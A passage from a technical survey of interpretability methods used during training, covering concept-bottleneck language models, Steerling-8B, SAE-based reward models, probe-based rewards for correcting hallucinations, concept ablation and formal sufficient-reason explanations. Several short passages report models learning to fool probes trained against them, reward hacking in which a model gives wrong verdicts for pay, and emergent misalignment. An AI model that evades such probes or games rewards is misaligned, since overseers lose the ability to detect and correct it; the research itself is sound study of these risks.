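where $Z$ scales the maximum to 1. They applied this and other measures to image models whose concept labels came from AI models instead of experts. Some predicted the right answers from poor concepts, and accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated. Doing the same for a CB-LLM would require people to label the concepts in a sample of texts.

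Debole and colleagues also note that leakage may not always be worth avoiding, since in some settings it has made models more robust when people correct the models' concepts. But leakage harms someone who relies on the concept names to understand a decision.

### Generating text

No list of concepts is long enough to determine every next word, so for text generation Sun and colleagues added both a concept layer and a parallel layer of unnamed units to Llama 3 8B. A linear output layer takes both as input. The model could come to rely on the unnamed units so heavily that the named concepts no longer affect its output.

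They counter this with an adversary, a small classifier that tries to read the concept from the unnamed units. The classifier trains to succeed, while the unnamed layer trains to leave it with equal probabilities for every concept. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversary}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{unnamed}} + \lambda R(W).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$ trains the named units to recognise their concepts, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversary}}$ trains the adversary, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{unnamed}}$ trains the unnamed layer to defeat the adversary. The concepts were the datasets' own classes, such as sports or business news, so here each named unit is supposed to encode a class.

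To test control, they set one concept's unit to a high value and the others to zero, then checked whether the generated text matched the concept. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success with adversary | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering success without adversary | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
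| Perplexity with adversary | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned Llama | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

The adversary clearly makes the named units matter more. Perplexity was nearly double the ordinary model's on Yelp and more than a third higher on two other datasets. Sun and colleagues describe the two models' perplexity as similar, noting that disfluent text can reach about 500.

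### Steerling-8B

By 2026, this approach had grown from a handful of concepts to tens of thousands. In February the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that had a concept layer throughout pretraining. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked words and generates text in blocks instead of strictly one token after another. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), who describe the design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning could use the same constraints but with weaker guarantees, because it has to reorganise existing representations.

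Just before the output, the model replaces its internal state $h$ with a sum of three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i.$$

Each known concept $i$ has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. The part $\hat{u}$ has the same form as the known-concept part $\hat{k}$ but uses unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible next token $y$ splits exactly into $\hat{k}^\top W_y + \hat{u}^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$, where $W_y$ holds the output weights for that token.

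The names come from an automated system that labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. A label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so training uses the probability that it occurs at least once, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t})$, where $k_{i,t}$ is the activation at token $t$. For example, two tokens with activations of 0.5 give a probability of 0.75. Further losses train the unnamed part to capture what the true labels don't account for in $h$ and to avoid duplicating the named concepts.

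Madsen and colleagues discuss leakage, in which a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named after. If a unit called "sports" also encodes gender, its calculated contribution is exactly right, but its name doesn't fully describe what it encodes. The language-modelling loss encourages leakage, since the extra information helps to predict the next token. They therefore replace the model's concept activations with the true labels, which carry nothing extra. They do this in every training step at first and less often later, so the protection weakens as the model starts to rely on its own estimates.

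A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this objection, because the activations enter the sum, so changing one generally changes the output scores. However, the known concepts could contribute little compared with the unnamed ones, which do hold recognisable information. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples including British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. The decomposition also covers only the last step, so it can show that "sports" raised the score of a word, but not why the rest of the network activated "sports".

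Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, but Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computation. The layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale, while the measures of interpretability improved. Guide Labs did not release its training code, which makes these results harder to reproduce.

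Guide Labs also proposes concept control as an alternative to some safety training. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how to find the concepts that contributed to a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppress them while the model runs. How well this works also depends on leakage, because suppressing a concept removes only what its unit encodes.

### Reward models built from features

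Named concepts can also be built into the reward model used in preference optimisation. An ordinary reward model gives a score without showing which qualities of the response earned it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of SAE features and which doesn't need concept labels.

They first train the SAE on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, using only the last token of each sentence because they want features that describe whole sentences. For an activation $h$, the features are

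$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{pre}}$ are learned and TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. For the 8B version of Llama 3, this means 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then discard the layers above the middle and compute the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

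The weights $w_i$ and the lower layers train on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual reward-model loss, while the SAE stays frozen. Afterwards, GPT-4o writes a description of each feature based on passages that activate it. For example, a feature described as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight.

On RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models rank responses, the largest SARM scored 73.6, the highest in the comparison, ahead of a 27B reward model (72.5), GPT-4.1 (72.3) and a reward model based on the full Llama 3.1 8B (71.8). Two smaller versions scored 64.2 and 62.5. Replacing the pretrained SAE with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the large model's score to 68.4, and training the SAE on all tokens instead of the last token of each sentence gave 71.5. The pretrained SAE's features therefore seem to help. Comparing SARM with a truncated Llama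 that has an ordinary output layer would test more directly how much, if at all, they lower the score.

The descriptions are less convincing than the scores. GPT-4o described one feature as "ethical considerations", but one passage that activated it was a stock offer to answer further questions. If that feature responds to polite closing lines, its positive weight rewards politeness as well as ethics.

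Training may also change what the features mean. The SAE is frozen, but the layers below it continue to learn, and no term in the loss ties a feature to its original meaning. In this respect SARM resembles a joint bottleneck with $\lambda = 0$. GPT-4o writes the descriptions after training, so they refer to the finished model, but by then a feature may mix several ideas.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control SARM's rewards by changing the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Rewards for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of rewards for other responses barely changed. The weight has no effect when its feature is inactive, so this stability was partly guaranteed. Neither this test nor RewardBench 2 shows how a language model would behave after training on SARM's rewards. That training would not make the language model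 more interpretable, although developers would know more about what they had rewarded.

### Testing explanations of a reward model

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and train a second model to explain it. *RewardExplainer* does this without a fixed list of concepts. The explainer receives a prompt and two responses and describes behaviours, such as breaking a procedure into ordered steps, that may account for the difference in reward.

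The explainer is first trained with SFT on descriptions by GPT-4o, and then proposes several behaviours for each new pair of responses. Another language model makes two edits for each proposal, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. Passing proposals become the preferred outputs for DPO, and an equal number of failing ones become the rejected outputs.

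For one reward model and an explainer based on Qwen3 4B, DPO raised the share of proposals that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, while GPT-4o reached 36%. Explanations correctly predicted the reward model's preference in 92% of cases, up from 74%. The pass rate improved for all nine combinations of three reward models and three explainers but never reached 50%. Some failures may be due to the edits, since it is hard to add one behaviour to a response without changing anything else.

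The researchers also used the explanations to find flaws. From 50 pairs of responses, they identified six superficial habits that a reward model seemed to favour, including padding and unnecessarily assertive wording. They added these habits to rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep ranking those responses lower. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, one model's score rose from 70.2 to 77.8. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8, and this control accounted for more than half of the improvement for all three reward models. General judging ability rose slightly for one reward model and fell slightly for the other two.

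### Choosing concepts for a listener

An accurate list of concepts may still be useless to someone who doesn't know the terms. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO to fit concept explanations of a fixed image classifier's predictions to their audience. A "speaker" model selects a few claims from a list, such as that a bird has a red head or doesn't have a striped wing. A "listener" model then guesses the classifier's prediction from those claims, without seeing the image.

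The speaker writes four explanations $u$ for each image $x$, and the method ranks them by

$$\frac{\text{TP} + \gamma\,\text{TN}}{|u|} + \alpha\, P_L(\hat{y} \mid u).$$

TP is the number of correct claims that a feature is present, TN is the number of correct claims that a feature is absent, and $|u|$ is the total number of claims in the explanation. $P_L(\hat{y} \mid u)$ is the probability the listener assigns to the classifier's prediction $\hat{y}$. With $\gamma = 0.4$, two correct claims of presence and one of absence score $2.4/3 = 0.8$. The ranking provides the preference pairs for DPO. The listener then trains on the new explanations, and the cycle repeats.

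Listeners identified the predicted bird species 13% of the time with $\alpha = 0$, where only the truth of the claims counts, and 53% of the time with $\alpha = 0.2$. On chest X-rays, their accuracy rose from 85% to 99%. Teneggi and colleagues also simulated doctors who prefer clinical terms and patients who prefer everyday ones. The explanations adapted to each group without making the listener less accurate.

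Because the speaker and listener train together, they could develop a code that means little to people. The ranking can also favour some false claims. In an explanation with six claims, replacing a correct claim of presence with a false one lowers the score by about 0.17, while making the listener certain can raise it by up to 0.2. A study with 40 people suggests that the explanations are still meaningful to humans. Participants chose among five species from the claims alone, and they did better when the speaker had been trained for a listener, especially one that preferred claims about the head, colours and patterns. However, the researchers had selected species that were easy for the listener models.

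The first term in the ranking, which Teneggi and colleagues call fidelity, measures whether the claims are true of the image. A classifier might recognise a bird from the water behind it, and the speaker could still get a perfect score by describing the bird's red head. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify the concepts the classifier used, and suggest that future versions could count only claims about concepts that are statistically important to the classifier's predictions.

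## Using the model's internal features as a training signal

Developers can also use interpretability tools to steer training. A probe or an SAE feature measures how strongly a model represents some property, and developers can turn that measurement into a reward or a penalty. This is most useful when checking the property from the text alone takes a lot of work. The method doesn't explain anything to users of the finished model, who see only its answers, though the developers know which property they rewarded.

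### Rewarding corrections with probes

Checking for hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact, is expensive. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and checking them takes a capable model with web search. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire instead used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims and to correct those it does make.

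The probes first needed labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, checked about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, and found 23% of them unsupported. It also graded about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to deal with the unsupported claims. Four probes learned to reproduce these judgements from Gemma's activations. One locates claims in the text, one estimates whether a claim is false, and the other two grade corrections and retractions. Reinforcement learning then repeats four steps:

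1. Gemma writes answers, and the first two probes flag claims that are probably false.
2. For each flagged claim, Gemma writes 32 interventions. Each one keeps the claim, corrects it or retracts it.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each intervention, and the relevant probe grades it from the copy's activations.
4. Training makes the interventions that scored above their group's average more likely.

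If $p$ is the probe's estimate that an intervention succeeded, the reward is essentially

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{clip}(p,\, 0.1,\, 0.95) & \text{for a correction} \\ 0.65\,\text{clip}(p - \lambda,\, 0.1,\, 0.95) & \text{for a retraction.} \end{cases}$$

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so retractions receive a smaller reward, and $\lambda$ rises when they make up more than 40% of the interventions. Illegible text receives a reward of −0.2 and vague text receives 0, as judged by the original Gemma.

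The probes can also run while the finished model answers questions. When they flag a claim, the model writes an intervention into the answer and continues from there. The table shows the reduction in hallucinations compared with the original Gemma. Some figures are derived from the paper's detailed results.

| Model | Without interventions | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | – | 31% |
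| SFT on the graded interventions | 0% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 32 interventions | 10% | 58% |

The 58% result therefore depends mostly on running the probes alongside the model. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 come from the model making fewer false claims by itself and 13 from interventions that resolve the flagged claims. The other 35 come from the effect of the interventions on the rest of the answer. The model apparently becomes more cautious after its earlier claims have been corrected, and it makes slightly fewer claims (59 per answer instead of 64).

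Interventions still fail often. The probes catch 56% of the trained model's false claims, and of those the model corrects 22%, retracts 36% and mishandles 42%. It also almost never keeps correct claims that the probes wrongly flag, whereas the original Gemma kept roughly 30% to 45% of them. This affects about one correct claim per answer, and the 58% figure already includes this effect. The reward is a likely cause, because the model earns no reward for keeping a claim, and the grading probes were trained only on interventions on false claims.

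In about 3% of answers, a bad intervention disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a false detail, then wrongly retracted its claim to know of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

### Costs and side effects

Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. The comparison covers only the scoring, not the millions of Gemini labels that the probes had already required.

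An alternative that needs fewer resources is to have Gemma grade its own interventions in words. Prasad and colleagues compared the two methods by using each to choose the best of 256 interventions from the untrained model. The probes' choices resolved 34% of the caught false claims, and Gemma's resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made the model hallucinate more.

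They conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of the interventions, but that Gemma can't put this ranking into words. That may be true, but the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma wrote its grades without that training. It would be fairer to compare the probes with a version of Gemma trained on the same labels to write grades. Training on the labels may also explain why these probes were useful when the general activation-reading tools in the CHIVE experiments were not.

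On most of ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored within about one percentage point of the original. The largest change was a drop in MMLU accuracy from 69.2% to 67.2%. Some of the tests may have been too crude to detect a loss, since the original Gemma scored only 23.3% on MATH here, against a published 83.8%. The lower hallucination rate doesn't seem to come from saying less. Without interventions, the trained model made as many claims per answer as the original, and Gemini rated its answers better than the original's 50.9% of the time.

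### Probes after training

Training a model against a probe can teach it to fool the probe. If the reward came from the activations of the model being trained, the model could change how it represents a false claim while still making it. Taking the activations from a frozen copy prevents this, because the trained model can affect the copy's activations only through the text it writes. The trained model could still learn to write text that the probe scores too highly.

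To check whether the probes still worked, Prasad and colleagues ran the grading probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose among 32 interventions. The chosen interventions corrected about 23% of the caught false claims and retracted about 32%, nearly the same rates as when the probes ran on the frozen copy. The probes that flag claims caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged these results, so its consistent errors would not show up. Prasad and colleagues warn that the probes might fail under more training.

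Other evidence suggests that a model can keep an accurate internal representation even when its answers become less honest. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on logic puzzles with a reward that also paid for one of the two possible verdicts when the model gave no valid proof. In some runs the model learned to give that verdict even when it was wrong. On the easier puzzles, a probe fitted before this training could still tell which verdict was right. The probe played no part in the reward, however, so the model had no incentive to evade it. (Whether developers should train on tools that they also need for oversight is a separate dispute.)

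### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Training can also use internal features to limit what a model learns from its data. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of mathematics solutions written in pirate speech. A model that trains on them gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the representation of an unwanted concept during fine-tuning. If the concept corresponds to a direction $v$ of length 1 in the model's activations, ablating it means replacing each activation $h$ with

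$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

The model then has to fit the training data without using that direction, which should favour solutions that don't depend on the concept. For example, if the data are consistent with both "solve the problem" and "agree with the user", removing the direction for agreement makes solving the problem easier to learn than agreeing.

CAFT is less likely to work if the model can't fit the data without the concept. Goodfire describes such a failure for a related technique, which removes a concept's direction from the gradient (the update that training makes) instead of from the activations. If the model needs the concept to fit the data, it eventually finds another way to represent it. A model trained only on pirate speech might do the same under CAFT.

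*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a penalty instead of complete removal to try to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The penalty adds to the SFT loss only when selected SAE features move in the harmful direction beyond their values in a frozen copy of the model. Misalignment can still return if training continues for long enough.

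Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested several related methods on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. They first used an SAE to find features that were more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. These differences in activation predicted how DPO would change the features in Llama 3.1 8B's responses, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. The features also suggested that Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the model became easier to misuse after DPO.

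The most successful method overall was reward shaping, which subtracts a concept's score from the reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s_u(x, y).$$

Here $s_u(x, y)$ is how strongly the response expresses the unwanted concept $u$, as measured by a probe, an SAE feature or a similar tool. A negative $\lambda$ encourages the concept instead. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the accuracy gained from DPO.

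Concepts that occur together were harder to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce a single formatting habit, such as bold text, other habits such as emojis and tables usually declined as well. They also targeted four narrower behaviours, including flattery in answers about physics and invented links in answers on sensitive topics. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Increasing $\lambda$ returned general sycophancy only to its level before DPO, and very large values lowered accuracy without further benefit.

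### Interpretability and usefulness

These methods would be easier to apply if the features that people understand best were also the most useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether this is true for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations while it generates text. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity (how few features are active at once).

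Wang and colleagues scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new passages would activate it. They scored steering by having another model judge whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They compared the two resulting rankings of SAEs using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

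The result was 0.298, so the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The association was stronger for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative for the two least sparse groups (−0.22 and −0.05). When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 on a scale from 0 to 2.

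Wang and colleagues report that the association disappears after this selection ($\tau = -0.07$). However, this figure relates interpretability to each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final steering score. A large percentage improvement is harder for an SAE that already steered well. The result shows that interpretable SAEs didn't gain more from selection, but they may still have steered better afterwards.

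Steering a finished model also differs from training one. The formatting experiments by Bhalla and colleagues are more relevant because they used internal features in training. A linear probe for one formatting habit often responded to formatting in general, so training with it suppressed several habits at once. SAE features were more specific and had fewer side effects, but they also reduced formatting less overall. This may be because an SAE splits a concept such as bold text into several narrow features, and suppressing one leaves the others active. A feature's narrowness can therefore make it easy to name but also prevent it from controlling the behaviour by itself.

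### Feature meanings during reinforcement learning

A reward based on a feature also assumes that the feature keeps its meaning while the model changes. The same assumption matters for SARM, the reward model built from SAE features. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features in Qwen2.5 1.5B as it trained on mathematics with GRPO. SAEs trained separately at each stage would number their features differently, so they trained one SAE on activations from 13 stages of training and kept it fixed. The drift of feature $f$ is the change in its average activation between the start and the end of training:

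$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0).$$

Most features changed little, and the large changes were concentrated in about ten of them. The largest drift near the output was more than four times the largest drift in the early layers. The sets of features active before and after training overlapped by 72%. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical symbols.

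This matched the change in behaviour. Training raised the share of answers in the required format from 9% to 53%, but accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features' directions to the original model, 60% of its answers had the right format and accuracy was 33.3%. Longer training improved the mathematics more, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

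The steering result suggests that these formatting directions have similar effects before and after training. But for most features, the study assumes, without testing, that the meaning stays the same. Fixing the SAE guarantees that feature 4974, for example, always refers to the same direction, but training could change what the model uses that direction for. A direct test would describe each feature using the original model and check whether the description still predicts when the feature is active in the trained model. The SAE also left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it may have missed some changes.

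Du and colleagues also studied ordinary reinforcement learning, which created no incentive to alter any particular feature. Bhalla and colleagues found less stability when they used a refusal direction to steer the model during DPO. After training, adding that direction had less effect on how often the model refused. Recomputing the direction from the trained model restored only part of the effect, so training had probably changed how the model represents refusal. Steering the rejected responses instead of the preferred ones preserved the direction better.

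## Explanations with formal guarantees

Probes, SAE features and faithfulness metrics produce estimates, which can be wrong about a particular explanation. A formal criterion is an exact condition that an explanation either meets or fails, so in principle one can prove that the explanation of a given answer meets it. For classifiers, the main condition of this kind is the sufficient reason.

### Sufficient reasons

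Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an input with $n$ features, and $S$ some of those features. Write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for an input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from another input $z$. As Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) define it in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, $S$ is a sufficient reason for the prediction $f(x)$ if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible } z.$$

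Suppose a toy classifier answers "New York" or "Rome" based on four yes-or-no features of a question. Feature 1 is that the user favours New York, feature 2 that the question mentions winter, feature 3 that it mentions snow, and feature 4 that it contains "please". The classifier answers "New York" if feature 1 is present or if features 2 and 3 both are:

$$f(x) = x_1 \lor (x_2 \land x_3).$$

A question with all four features gets the answer "New York". The set {1} is a sufficient reason, because all eight settings of the other three features give the same answer. The set {2, 3} is also sufficient. The set {2} is not, because the answer becomes "Rome" when features 1 and 3 are absent.

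The whole input is always a sufficient reason, so only small ones are informative. A reason is minimal if dropping any one feature makes it insufficient. Both {1} and {2, 3} are minimal, but only {1} is the smallest. A simple procedure for finding a minimal reason starts with the whole input and goes through the features one at a time, dropping each one if those left are still sufficient. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it drops feature 1, keeps 2 and 3, drops 4 and returns {2, 3}. In the reverse order, it returns {1}. Both explanations are correct, but only one includes the user's opinion.

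The strict definition often gives long reasons, so researchers also use three variants:

- A baseline sufficient reason has to preserve the prediction only when the other features take one fixed set of values. If these values are all "absent", {2} fails. If the baseline includes a mention of snow, {2} passes.
- A probabilistic sufficient reason has to preserve the prediction with at least some probability when the other features are random. With each feature equally likely to be present or absent, {2} preserves "New York" 75% of the time.
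- A robust sufficient reason has to preserve the prediction for every setting within a given range. For an image, the range might let each remaining pixel change by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

### The difficulty of finding small reasons

Checking a reason by brute force means trying every setting of the other features. If 10 of 100 yes-or-no features are fixed, the other 90 have $2^{90}$ settings, or about $10^{27}$. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that checking a reason for a neural network is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

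Finding the smallest reason is harder still. Even a machine that could check any single reason instantly would probably have no fast way to search all the possible subsets. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that guaranteeing a robust reason within a factor of slightly less than $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest is just as hard as finding the smallest. These results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be easier, and heuristic methods can be fast if they give up the guarantee.

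When a reason is allowed to fail with some probability, adding a feature to it can make it worse. Suppose the toy question mentions winter and snow but the user has no opinion, so the answer is still "New York". With no features fixed, random settings give "New York" 62.5% of the time. Fixing the absence of an opinion lowers this to 25%. Dropping features one at a time therefore no longer reliably finds a minimal reason, and finding one is hard even when the model is a decision tree.

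### Sufficient Subset Training

Instead of searching for a reason afterwards, developers can train a network to supply one. The idea of building explanations into a network in this way goes back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), who introduced self-explaining neural networks in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. In its basic form, their network predicts

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x),$$

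where $h_i(x)$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $\theta_i(x)$ is a weight that the network computes for each input. The concepts and weights are the explanation. An extra loss term penalises weights that misstate how the prediction responds to small changes, because otherwise the weights could vary so quickly that they would explain nothing.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur's method, Sufficient Subset Training (SST), applies the same idea to sufficient reasons. Each training step has four parts:

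1. The network reads the input and produces a prediction $h_1(x)$ and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature, $h_2(x)$. The features that score at least 0.5 form the subset $S$.
2. The software builds a masked input, which keeps the features in $S$ and replaces the rest.
3. The network makes a second prediction from the masked input.
4. Training lowers the combined loss
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{card}}.$$

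$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}$ is large when the second prediction disagrees with the first, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{card}}$ is the sum of the feature scores. Without this last term, the network could select the whole input.

The replacement in the second step determines which kind of sufficiency the network learns. Baseline masking uses a fixed value, such as black pixels or a special mask token, while probabilistic masking uses random values. Robust masking uses an adversarial attack to search for small changes to the unselected features that would alter the prediction.

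Bassan and colleagues tested SST on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), film reviews (IMDB) and sentence pairs (SNLI). The fourth column gives the share of test inputs for which the subset preserved the prediction under the kind of masking used in training.

| Dataset | Masking | Share of input selected | Subset sufficient | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
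| MNIST | Robust | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | Robust | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| IMDB | Baseline | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| IMDB | Probabilistic | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
| SNLI | Baseline | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
| SNLI | Probabilistic | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

SST's clearest advantage is speed, because it produces the explanation with the prediction, in a thousandth of a second or less. Methods that search for a reason in an ordinary network took about two to four minutes per image on ImageNet and 15 to 22 seconds per film review. SST moves much of this computation into training, which took four to seven times as long with robust masking.

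SST did not always produce better reasons than the search methods. On ImageNet, the search method Anchors passed 89% of the tests while selecting 20% of the pixels, whereas SST passed 81%. On film reviews with baseline masking, the search method SIS passed 97.9% of the tests, almost as many as SST, and selected fewer words. SST did much better on sentence pairs, where the best search method passed only 49% of the tests with baseline masking.

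The 11 or so pixels that SST selects in a digit may have little to do with why the network recognises it. Robust masking resembles training against adversarial attacks, so it may make the network less sensitive to small changes anywhere in the image. If no such changes can alter a prediction, the empty set is a robust sufficient reason. Running the same attack with no pixels fixed would show how much the selected ones contribute.

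SST did worse when the changes were larger. On CIFAR-10, raising the allowed change per pixel from 0.12 to 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) cut the pass rate to 68% and lowered accuracy by 14 points. When the unselected pixels could take any random value, SST selected half of the image and still passed only 16% of the tests.

In the language experiments with probabilistic masking, the network selected close to half of the words. Bassan and colleagues noticed in a digit experiment that the selected share stays at about 50% when the size penalty is very weak, because an untrained network selects about half of the features arbitrarily. The network trained on text may likewise have learned to classify reviews from a nearly arbitrary half of their words, which would keep the loss low but explain little.

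A subset of the input that is sufficient under one kind of masking is often insufficient under another. For SNLI, subsets trained with the mask token passed 96% of baseline tests but only 45% of tests with random words. For digits, subsets trained with robust masking passed 12% of baseline tests. A claim that an explanation is sufficient therefore means little unless the reader knows what replaced the rest of the input.

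### Proving sufficiency for one input

SST encourages sufficiency but doesn't prove it. A pass rate of 99% is an average over test inputs, and even a pass on one input means only that the attack found no counterexample, though another attack might.

A proof has to cover every allowed input. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* with a small network that assigns the input (0, 1, 1) to class 2. To check whether the second and third features are a sufficient reason, they fix both at 1 and let the first take any value between 0 and 1. They then calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, such as 3 and 5 for the first hidden unit. At the output, the score for class 1 lies between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. The class 2 score is therefore always higher, which proves that the two fixed features are sufficient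 without testing each of the infinitely many possible inputs.

In larger networks, exact ranges take too much computation, so verifiers use wider ones that are certain to contain the true values. If the winning class's range still lies above the others, the proof is valid, but if the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues speed up the process by merging similar units into a smaller network, built so that any sufficient reason for the smaller network's prediction is also sufficient for the original's. Most of the explanations they tested from heuristic methods were not sufficient.

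Finding a minimal reason requires a check for each feature, and dropping several at once is risky. In the toy question with all four features present, one can drop the user's opinion or the mention of winter, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding up the worst-case effects of a group of features before dropping the group. It produces formal explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, where exact methods are impractical.

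A verifier may also reach its time limit before it can decide whether a pixel matters. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives the example of a digit classifier with about 230,000 nonlinear units. The usual procedure keeps every undecided pixel, so the explanation covers much of the image. The paper's method instead separates the pixels into three groups: those proved irrelevant, those for which the verifier has found a change that alters the prediction, and those that remain unknown. This is less tidy than a single minimal reason, but readers can see which pixels are known to affect the prediction and which are undecided because of the verifier's limits.

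SST could also be combined with formal verification. Because SST outputs a complete candidate subset, a verifier would need only one check, instead of one per pixel, to establish whether the subset is sufficient. Proving that no smaller subset is sufficient would still take more checks.

### From classifiers to generated text

The networks in these experiments choose from a fixed list of labels. Applying the same criterion to a model that writes free text raises several problems.

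A verifier can enclose all small changes to a pixel in one range, but text is discrete and has no equally natural notion of a small change. Replacing "now" with "not", for example, can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If a reason leaves ten words free and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, there are about $10^{47}$ combinations.

Nearly all of these combinations are also gibberish. The user's remark "I'm fairly sure it's New York" might determine the model's answer to every sensible question but not when random words surround it. Under the strict definition, the remark would fail as a sufficient reason because of inputs that nobody would write. SST reduces this problem by training the network on masked inputs, but this training also changes the network being explained. Restricting the test to sensible questions would be better, but verifiers have no formal definition of a sensible question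 to use.

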